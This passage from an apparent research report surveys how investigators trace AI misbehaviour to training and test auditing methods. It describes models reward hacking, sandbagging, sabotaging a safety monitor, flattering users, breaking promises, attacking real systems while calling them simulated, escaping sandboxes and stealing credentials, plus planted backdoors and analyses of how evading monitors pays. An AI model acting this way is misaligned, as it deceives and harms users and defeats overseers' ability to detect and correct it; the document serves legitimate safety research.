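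Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that METR needs good relations with AI companies, and that they knew their report might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators. They write that this affected their judgement calls while drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, although they stand by their conclusions. Readers can't tell which judgement calls were affected, so this may be a bigger problem than the redactions, many of which are marked. To its credit, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them the fuller records that changed their account.

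METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It covers all four Claude incidents and gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators. The initial term is eight weeks. The two organisations can extend it, and Anthropic has said it intends to give METR as much time as it needs.

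## Can the behaviour be traced to something in training?

The transcript of an incident can't show how training produced the behaviour, and OpenAI excluded that question from the outside investigation. To answer it, an investigator needs the training run's records, which only the developer has, and often must also retrain the model.

The cause could be a flawed grader, a batch of faulty tasks, or something the model learned before reinforcement learning began. To link one of these to an incident, the investigator has to find out when the behaviour first appeared and what could have rewarded it, then test whether a model trained without the suspected cause would have behaved differently.

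### What the training logs have to hold

The average reward can rise because the model's work is improving or because a hack is spreading, and a curve of the average alone can't distinguish the two. In the rubric-training study by Wang and colleagues, the reward was a grader's mark for quality plus a bonus of 0.5 for answers with an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. Suppose that early in such a run the average mark is 0.60 and 4% of answers earn the bonus, so the average reward is 0.62. Later the average mark is 0.55 and 60% of answers earn the bonus, so the average reward is 0.85. Someone reading the log could see that quality had fallen only if it stored the mark and the bonus separately.

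Verma (2026) gives similar advice in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a handbook organised around failed training runs. If the reward rises while results on held-out tests fall, the developer should start by checking the reward's components and auditing the model's behaviour. But the held-out tests need enough samples for their results to be trusted. The ranking in one of Verma's comparisons changed when the test grew from 36 samples to 500.

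The log also has to include complete runs, because scores can mislead even with a second, better grader. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers trained models on programming problems with an exploitable checker and also scored the models' programs with a secure one. Many programs that passed only the exploitable checker were real attempts to solve the problem, with bugs that checker's tests didn't cover, and the scores alone could not distinguish them from hacks.

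Developers should keep every version of the grader. If they replace a judge at step 300 and the reward jumps, they can use the old judge to score outputs from just before and just after the change. If the old judge gives both sets similar scores, the jump came from the new judge, not from the model. Saved checkpoints let investigators test earlier versions of the model for behaviour that nobody thought to record at the time.

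### Dating the onset

A hack usually spreads over many training steps, so its onset depends partly on how the investigator defines it. Wang and colleagues tracked the average gap between the full reward and the quality mark, and the share of top-scoring answers that contained the rewarded feature. They smoothed both signals and defined the onset as the first step at which both exceeded a threshold.

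They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds, took the most common result as the reference onset, and reported the full range. Since the bonus was 0.5, a gap threshold of 0.10 meant that a fifth of all answers were earning it. The range was four steps wide for one hack but 142 for another, in which the model gradually adopted a three-part format. Giving a single onset step for a gradual hack like that would be falsely precise.

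Investigators of a real incident don't have a separate quality mark that they know to be free of the bias. The researchers therefore built an agent that saw only what an ordinary log might contain: the training step, the task and its rubric, the answer, and the total score. In its successful searches, the agent worked from the whole run down to a short stretch of it:

1. It sampled answers from early, middle and late in training to see how they had changed.
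2. It picked a feature that might explain the change, such as a stock closing phrase.
3. It measured how common the feature was at widely spaced steps, to find one step before the rise and one after it.
4. It examined the steps between these two more closely, and checked that the feature persisted afterwards.

The paper describes three successful searches and one failure in detail.

| Feature | Reference onset (range) | Agent's answer |
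|---|---|---|
| "Feel free" closings in health answers | 91 (91–95) | 91 |
| Talk of empowerment in instruction-following answers | 116 (115–161) | 115 |
| Self-praise in instruction-following answers | 478 (478–492) | 480 |
| Talk of empowerment, second search | 116 (115–161) | 631 |

The agent wasn't told which features to look for. It could find the stock phrases by counting words, but to find self-praise it had to read high-scoring answers and refine its hypothesis, because the model could praise itself in many ways. In the failed search, a version of the agent built on another language model mainly compared the first and last checkpoints. It correctly saw that the model was hacking by the end, but reported the final step as the start of the hacking. The researchers chose these four searches to illustrate the method, so the results don't measure its accuracy.

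### Why the onset can come long after the cause

In this study, an investigator who looked for a change in training around step 478, when the behaviour began, would find none. The bonus for self-praise had been part of the reward from the start, but the model did not learn to exploit it until then.

The delay depended on how strongly the feature was associated with successful answers early in training. Wang and colleagues measured this with an odds ratio, the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer divided by the odds in an unsuccessful one. On the instruction-following tasks, the ratio was 1.09 for talk of empowerment, 0.86 for the three-part format and 0.53 for self-praise. The onsets came in the same order, at steps 116, 301 and 478. A feature that often appears in successful answers gets reinforced along with them, so the model has more chances to receive the bonus.

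The cause can predate reinforcement learning. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Zhang (2026) planted examples in an earlier stage of training that taught two models to consult a tool controlled by an attacker. After that earlier stage, the attack succeeded in at most 0.2% of cases. Ordinary reinforcement learning then raised the success rate to between 40% and 98% on tasks like those in training, because the tool always gave correct answers and consulting it earned more reward than working alone. Neither the reward nor the reinforcement learning data contained anything malicious, so an investigator who examined only the reinforcement learning stage would see when the behaviour spread but would not find its source.

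Knowing when a hack began is more useful for ruling out causes than for identifying one. If the developers introduced a new grader after the hack began, that grader can't have started it, although it may have helped it spread.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's best-known case of tracing a behaviour to training involved an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company released the update on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

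The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to the use of memory, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought the user ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

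A reward signal can lose its influence in this way without changing. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the primary signal and 3 points higher on user ratings. If the primary signal is weighted 0.9 and ratings 0.1, flattery changes the total by −0.9 + 0.3 = −0.6, so training discourages it. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the change is −0.7 + 0.9 = +0.2, so training encourages it. A developer who checked each signal separately would find that both worked as before.

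OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new version looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy that could confirm their impression, and it released the model. The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it measured whether people liked the answers, which is close to what the new reward signal measured.

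The diagnosis is plausible. It describes a causal failure, because approval often accompanies a helpful answer without making it helpful. The evidence for the individual causes is weaker. OpenAI removed every change at once when it withdrew the update, so we can't tell from the improvement that followed how much the ratings contributed. To find out, OpenAI would have to repeat the training without the ratings and keep everything else the same.

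### The search for the origin of Mythos 5's excuses

Anthropic had a harder problem with Claude Mythos 5, which attacked real systems while insisting they were simulated, because no single update preceded the behaviour. Anthropic looked for the source of what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions.

The company first checked whether the problem was new. It built 12 simulated scenarios, ran each five times per model, and had a grader rate the severity of the biased reasoning from 1 to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4. Most of the earlier models, going back to the Claude 4 series, averaged between 4.5 and 5.9, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 scored below 2. The tendency was therefore older than Mythos 5, so the company couldn't limit its search to what was unusual about that model's training.

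The researchers then used a language model to search the training records and flag episodes in which the model being trained recognised a constraint, reasoned its way to a convenient conclusion and acted against the constraint. For Mythos 5, this happened in 3.4% of episodes early in reinforcement learning, 1.7% midway and 2.0% late. The most common reasoning, found in 42.1% of flagged episodes, was that the tests wouldn't check for the violation. Most of these cases were mild, and none came close to the severity of the real attack.

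The excuse Mythos 5 gave in the incident, that its surroundings were simulated, was much rarer in training. The model used it to justify reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour in about 0.025% of episodes, or one in 4,000. These episodes were concentrated in tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen. Some of the tasks were faulty and could not be solved as intended, so the model tried guessing passwords, inventing data or resetting other people's accounts. In one episode, it decided to use a colleague's credit card because it was in a sandbox, which was true there but not in the real incident.

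Anthropic concluded that its training did not obviously reward biased reasoning in a consistent way, because the rates hadn't risen. That is a reasonable inference about training as a whole, but a weaker one about the faulty tasks, where a shortcut may have been the only way to get any reward. A rate can also fall because the model gets better at the other tasks and so makes fewer excuses. A more direct test would compare the rewards of attempts at the same task with and without the excuse. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for this general kind of measurement, which estimates how much different training pressures contribute to making a trait more common.

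The most informative evidence came from two branches of one training run, which split midway through reinforcement learning from a checkpoint with an average severity of 5.2. One branch became the released Mythos 5, and its average severity fell to 4.1. The other trained on a wider range of alignment tasks, and its average fell to 2.8. In a typical alignment task, the developers make an ordinary assignment impossible and reward the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get round the obstacle.

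Anthropic tried early versions of a few of these tasks while developing Mythos 5 but left them out of the version it released. It suspected the tasks made the model lazy, and its employees found the version without them much more usable. That version also had a new penalty for unnecessary questions. Anthropic now calls removing the tasks a mistake and thinks it probably contributed to Mythos 5 being unusually misaligned compared with newer models.

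The branches are good evidence that more alignment training would have reduced biased reasoning, although each branch was a single training run and a repeat might have given a different result. They are weaker evidence about where the behaviour came from, because the shared checkpoint already scored higher than either branch. Anthropic found no single root cause.

### Creating the suspected cause on purpose

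Another approach is to train a model with the suspected cause and see what it does. Anthropic did this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025). The researchers taught models about some reward hacks, then trained them on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training where those hacks worked. Once the models learned to hack, they also misbehaved in unrelated tests, and some tried to sabotage the code of the research project studying them. Misalignment did not increase in runs where the model failed to learn the hacks.

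In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of Britain's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models, because outsiders can't inspect Claude or its training. They planted three hacks, one of which ended the program before the tests could run. When the instructions described the hacks and asked the models not to use them, all four models still learned to hack under most training settings.

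The effect on other behaviour was less consistent. Olmo 7B, a small model, framed a colleague in 65% of runs of one test but misbehaved in at most about 6% of runs in the others. The team compared its models with copies trained in the same way but with the hacks disabled. The increase in misalignment was clear for the larger Olmo 32B but less clear for Olmo 7B, because the 7B copy trained without hacks had also become slightly more misaligned. In one version of the experiment, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, ended up less misaligned than before.

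Golechha and colleagues also found that a common safeguard can make a hack harder to diagnose. When they penalised models for drifting too far from their starting point, the models still learned to hack, but their written reasoning more often described an honest attempt to solve the problem.

In 2026 Anthropic ran a much larger experiment, *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*. It trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production training environments that it knew were hackable. In simulated security exercises, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside organisations to get an answer key. It seemed well aligned in tests with no obvious grader, so ordinary alignment tests would probably have missed the problem. The checkpoint it was trained from never carried out an unauthorised attack, which shows that the additional training produced the behaviour.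 A comparison with a copy trained just as long on repaired environments would better test whether the hacks were responsible.

### Does ordinary training make a model care about its grader?

These experiments began with flaws that the researchers had planted or already knew about. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, instead studied checkpoints from an OpenAI training run that was meant to improve o3's abilities and included no safety training. It tested how far each checkpoint's behaviour depended on what it believed its grader rewarded.

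Telling the model in a prompt what the grader wants doesn't work well, because the model may suspect a test. The researchers instead trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented articles and papers. One copy learned that the grader rewards some feature f, while OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers it) − (rate of f when the leadership prefers it).

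A model that ignores both preferences has a gap of zero, and one that always sides with the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it couldn't finish its task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
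|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was already breaking the promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, so they didn't make it dishonest. They showed that it would keep its promises if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The gap also tended to grow in tests of harmless coding habits, such as a preference for one kind of loop, while the model's response to other authorities changed much less. A general increase in obedience would not explain that pattern.

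The result may explain why o3 hacked the scoring in METR's tests even though it received no reward. This explanation is unproven because the released o3 had further training that these checkpoints lacked.

Caring about the grader is also different from hacking it, since a model can hack out of habit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, adds that a model that cares a great deal about its grader can still behave well without hacking. But the two often occur together. When the researchers applied the method to a version of GPT-OSS-120B that Redwood Research had trained to hack, the average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

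### When training fails to produce hacking

EleutherAI tried to produce hacking by building about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit and training Qwen 3 models on them with many variations of reinforcement learning. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the instructions told them to look for exploits. By contrast, *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models often learned to exploit loopholes built into four games without being told to look for them.

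The choice of model seems to explain part of the difference. EleutherAI next fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 exploits and tested them on 13 others. After this training, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B had a similar ability to hack, each finding about 35% of the new exploits when asked to look for them. But GPT-OSS was much more likely to hack without being asked, using about 25% of the new exploits compared with fewer than 5% for Qwen.

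In one experiment by Golechha and colleagues, the models learned about the hacks only from invented documents. Both Olmo models went on to hack during reinforcement learning, but neither GPT-OSS model did, so GPT-OSS isn't simply more prone to hacking. An investigator therefore can't assume that a flaw that corrupted one model would have corrupted another, even with similar training.

### Showing that training did it, not just that it could

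These experiments show that certain kinds of training can produce reward hacking and worse. Someone investigating a particular incident needs to know whether that model's training did. The working-days agent might have learned to write lookup tables by training on programming tasks with visible answers. It might equally have learned this from examples in earlier training, or misread the request for reasons unrelated to either. If a second model trained on tasks with visible answers also learned to write lookup tables, the first explanation would be more plausible, but the others would still be possible.

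Theory has the same limitation. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses an agent that earns a reward for completing a mission and a penalty if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. In a simple version, the mission is worth R and the penalty is P. The agent succeeds with probability p if it obeys the rule and q if it breaks it, and the monitor catches a violation with probability d. Breaking the rule pays if

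qR − dP > pR.

Suppose R = 1, P = 5, p = 0.1 and q = 0.6. If the monitor catches 20% of violations, the expected value of breaking the rule is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, and the expected value of obeying it is 0.1. If the agent learns to evade the monitor and the detection rate d falls to 5%, the expected value of breaking the rule rises to 0.35. More training can thus make the agent less safe, even though the reward and the penalty stay the same.

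Baum argues that such incentives favour treating safety rules as obstacles, and that they can favour motivated reasoning even if the reward doesn't evaluate the reasoning. A model might also learn to respect the rules only in situations that resemble its alignment training. The analysis starts from the attack on Hugging Face and gives good reason to look for these incentives in the training records. It can't show that they were there, because that depends on which tasks the model trained on, how much reward those tasks gave and how often the monitors caught it.

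The most direct evidence would come from controlled retraining. The developers would return to a checkpoint from before the suspected cause took effect, continue training in two branches that differed only in that cause, and test both models in the situation from the incident. Google came close to this with its comparison run for Gemini, in which the accidental penalty did not apply to the written reasoning.

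One run of each kind may not be enough, because chance affects what a model learns during training. Suppose developers train three models with the suspected cause and three without it, and two of the first three develop the hack but none of the others do. If the cause made no difference, both hacking models would still fall into the first group one time in five. If the developers trained five of each, and all of the first group but none of the second developed the hack, the probability of getting that split by chance would be one in 252. Ten such runs would be extremely expensive for a frontier model, so developers may have to use a smaller model or a shorter stretch of training.

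A negative result can also be misleading. If two flaws in training were each enough to produce the hack, removing only one would leave the behaviour in place, and the developers could wrongly conclude that neither was a cause. They would have to remove both together to see the effect.

The faulty computer tasks are the obvious candidate for the cause of Mythos 5's behaviour. To test this, Anthropic could restart training from a checkpoint that predates the tasks, train one branch with them and one without, and replay the transcript of the attack with both models. The company has since repaired or removed many of these tasks, and its newer models' reasoning is less biased, but their training differed in too many other ways for that improvement to show whether the tasks were the cause.

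## How well do the methods do when the true cause is known?

Real incidents have no independently known cause to check a diagnosis against. That would be true of Claude Mythos 5 even if Anthropic repeated part of its training. *Model Incrimination* uses converging experiments as its standard of evidence, but these don't show how often such diagnoses are right.

Labels for real incidents can't substitute for known causes. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of publicly reported incidents, used a language model to classify them and instructed it to assume an ordinary error when uncertain. This guards against false accusations, but a diagnostic method with the same bias would agree with the labels whether or not it was accurate.

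To measure a method's accuracy, researchers have to plant the cause themselves. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a particular flaw, and a second team tries to find it without being told what it is.

### Anthropic's 2025 game

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described the best-known auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model's hidden objective was to do whatever reward models score highly, even when users wouldn't want it.

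*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic first trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models. One supposed bias was that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate, even when it is completely inappropriate. Further training then taught the model to exploit most of these biases and to hide its objective.

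Four teams investigated the model, and three found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and unusual prompts. Only one team lacked the weights and training data, so its failure is weak evidence about how much that access helped.

One kind of unusual prompt, which made the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples. Another, which had the model continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person, did so in 11.4%. Neither worked on the replica, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, after the researchers trained it to resist questioning. A sparse autoencoder had a feature that became active where the replica exploited a bias, but the feature also responded to chemistry, and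 the researchers don't know whether a team would have recognised its meaning.

Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself may be more productive. *Diff Mining* (2026) looked for words that had become more probable after training in a model with the same 52 biases. The top words included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language that one of the biases concerns) and "AI", which pointed to the biases' common theme.

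### Automated auditors

Unlike a human team, a language model can play the same game many times without remembering the answer, so researchers can measure how often it succeeds and which tools help. In July 2025, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an agent with chat, interpretability and data-analysis tools solved the Anthropic game in 13% of attempts and often fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so it might do worse on a new game.

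Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) later ran a larger test in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, using two methods to teach each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, which gave 56 models. In one behaviour, which resembles the working-days case, the model hard-codes the test cases of impossible problems and presents the result as a complete solution.

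The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It made ten guesses after each investigation and succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The table gives its average success rate with some of the tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access required | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text, with no chat format | Raw prompt | 58.0% |
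| The model writes the user's messages | Raw prompt | 53.2% |
| The investigator chooses the first words of the reply | Start of the reply | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | Chat | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | Weights | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools used a varied set of prompts written by a second language model. Without those prompts, they did no better than ordinary chat. Honesty steering made results worse because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

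The investigator's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. Averaged over all tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the easiest group, tools that read or change activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more thoroughly not to confess, the same tools lowered it by three to four percentage points.

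A tool can also find a clue that the investigator fails to use. In models that hard-coded test cases, the sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code but never checked for hard-coding.

These success rates are generous, because an investigator of a real incident can't submit ten different explanations. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

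Another approach is to train a second model to imitate the suspect one, then question the imitator. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) trained fresh copies of Llama on AuditBench models' answers to everyday questions. The imitators picked up the hidden behaviour more readily than the habit of concealing it. An auditor that didn't know the behaviour saw three answers to direct questions and identified at least its topic in 78% of trials with the imitators, compared with 38% with the originals. Imitators also admitted their behaviour more often, but the increase was much smaller when their base model differed from the original's, so the method is mainly useful to developers.

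### Games that include innocent models

A good auditing game includes innocent models, because otherwise an investigator could catch every guilty model by accusing all of them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes such a game, run by Britain's AI Security Institute. The investigators received five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but could have distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

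The investigators spent 160 person-hours on transcripts, prompts and probes, and classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly classified all three innocent models as sandbaggers. They then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved the innocent models too. In the end, they classified two of the five models correctly, slightly fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

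Anthropic's auditors did better against models that did not try to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated auditor tested all five models, and a researcher then correctly classified all of them within two hours by reading the auditor's reports and the most suspicious transcripts. The auditor's own summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but this was overlooked among thousands of transcripts.

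With only two benign models, this result is weak evidence about how often the method makes false accusations. A method that wrongly accuses half of all benign models would clear both a quarter of the time. The sabotage was also blatant. One model, asked to fix a crashing safety monitor, made the monitor's detection functions return nothing. Treutlein and colleagues expect sabotage that looks like an honest mistake to be much harder to catch, and think auditors may have to compare average performance across many tasks.

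### Two models that take the same action

In these games, the guilty and innocent models behave differently, so an investigator can win by finding the bad behaviour without explaining it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes a stricter test. Researchers prepare two models, M and M′, that take the same bad action, M for misaligned reasons and M′ by mistake. An investigator has to write a report that leads a third party, such as a language model acting as judge, to find M guilty but not M′.

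The researchers have tried a rough version based on SHADE-Arena, a set of tests in which an agent has a secret side task. The ordinary task is to pay back a friend whose email address contains "thompson", and the secret task is to send money to an address containing "thompsom". M receives the secret instructions. To make M′, the researchers had a model do the ordinary task, then changed every "thompson" in its context to "thompsom". M′ therefore seems to have paid the wrong person unknowingly.

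They call this version hacky and report no results from it. One weakness is that M follows an instruction, whereas in a real incident the motive would usually come from training. An investigator who saw everything the models had read could also tell them apart by spelling, because only M's context contains both addresses. Nobody appears to have published a full version of the test since.

A full version for reward hacking could use two agents that write the same working-days lookup table. Researchers would train one to believe that the five listed dates were the whole specification, and the other to know that they weren't but write the table anyway to pass. The hard part would be confirming that the second agent knew this. Training might instead give it a habit of writing lookup tables, and then the researchers would be wrong about the true cause. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge a similar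 problem with their sandbaggers, which may have had no real concept of sandbagging.

### How far one test can move a low prior

An investigator needs to know a test's error rates because most suspicious actions may well be innocent. Suppose that 5% of suspicious incidents are deliberate exploitation. A test incriminates the model in 80% of deliberate cases and, wrongly, in 10% of the others. (All these numbers are invented.) If the test incriminates a model, the probability that it acted deliberately is

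P(deliberate | incriminated) = (0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.04 / 0.135 ≈ 30%.

Out of 1,000 incidents, the test would correctly flag 40 as deliberate exploitation and wrongly flag 95. A positive result makes deliberate exploitation about six times as probable as before, but an innocent explanation is still more likely.

If the tests' errors are independent, each positive result multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.1 = 8, so a second raises the probability to 77% and a third to 96%.

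Suppose that the second test is another language model reading the same chain of thought. An honest agent may have written "I need to get past the checker" and meant only that its code had to be correct. If that sentence misled the first reader, it will probably mislead the second. If the second model repeats a correct accusation 90% of the time and a false one 70% of the time, its agreement multiplies the odds that the accusation is correct by only 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, and the probability rises from 30% to 35%. If both readers always made the same mistakes, the second would add no information.

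Language-model judges depend heavily on written reasoning. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) quotes results from Terminal-Wrench, a collection of agent transcripts. Judges caught 62% of hacks at a false-alarm rate of 5% when they could see the agent's reasoning, edited to remove explicit talk of hacking, and 44% when the reasoning was blanked out. These figures are for detecting hacks rather than identifying motives, but judges that rely on the same text are likely to make the same errors in both tasks.

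Descriptions of a model's activations partly share this weakness because they may only repeat what the model has written. Replaying the task with a change to what earns a high score, and counting how often the model hacks, gives more independent evidence because nobody has to interpret the reasoning. But if the model reacts to signs of a test, both its behavior in the replay and its reasoning could be misleading.

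Investigators can't yet put real error rates into this calculation. Taylor and colleagues say their ten models, five of them from a practice game, are too few to estimate these rates.

### Do results on planted flaws carry over?

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on a narrow subject biases its activations so strongly that simple tools can reveal the subject. A tendency that develops over a long and varied training run may leave no such trace. Sheshadri and colleagues list this as a limitation of AuditBench.

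Planted flaws could be harder to find from transcripts than flaws that arise in ordinary training. Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbagging models directly to underperform, so the models did not need to reason about it in writing. In METR's tests, by contrast, o3 often described its hacks as it carried them out.

The best evidence on transfer comes from *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which studied behaviours that nobody had planted. An automated investigator looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary responses, then edited the prompt to see what changed it. In one case, a model seemed to make a coding error because of misleading parameter names. Methods can be scored against the measured effect of each edit, even though the full cause remains unknown.

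A second agent had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Some versions of this agent could use a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. All three had helped in earlier auditing games, but here none improved on reading the transcript alone. Their outputs usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never indicated whether the feature had caused the behaviour.

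Most of these behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a short story. A plan to fool a grader might have a clearer representation in the activations. But the tools' failure on simple, checkable causes is a good reason to be cautious about their success in auditing games. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive.

Researchers have begun to test these tools on questions closer to diagnosis. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) measured whether the autoencoders' descriptions reveal that a hint misled a model, or that a model made something up without saying so. Early training improved every score, but longer training sometimes made the results worse.

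### No benchmark covers all three causes

Most auditing games test whether investigators can find a hidden aim or behaviour, so they are most relevant to deliberate exploitation. The Anthropic game also resembles causal failure, because adding chocolate to a recipe was supposed to earn reward without improving the recipe. But the teams had to find the model's aim rather than a flaw in a real reward.

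For failures of the reward itself, the true cause is known in Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiments and in the training runs with planted bonuses. But no investigator in these studies had to decide between extremal failure, causal failure and deliberate exploitation, and no published benchmark appears to test this.

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest detection benchmark, with 92,761 examples from eleven datasets. Its six categories describe what a hack looks like and what it targets, such as writing style or the code that computes the reward. A detector could therefore get a perfect score without distinguishing a knowing hack from a habitual one. The two best detectors with complete results had false-alarm rates of 2.2% and 3.5%, and the worst had 35.3%. The four strongest detectors were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on long runs with tools than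 on other examples.

Even detecting a hack can depend on an unstated judgement about its cause. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), language models tended to dismiss some hacks as engineering deficiencies, and still did so with a more directed prompt.

A benchmark for diagnosis would have to score each cause separately, because several can be present at once. For example, if an agent knowingly exploits a reward model that favours confident reports, an investigator who finds only the reward model's bias has missed that the agent was exploiting it knowingly.
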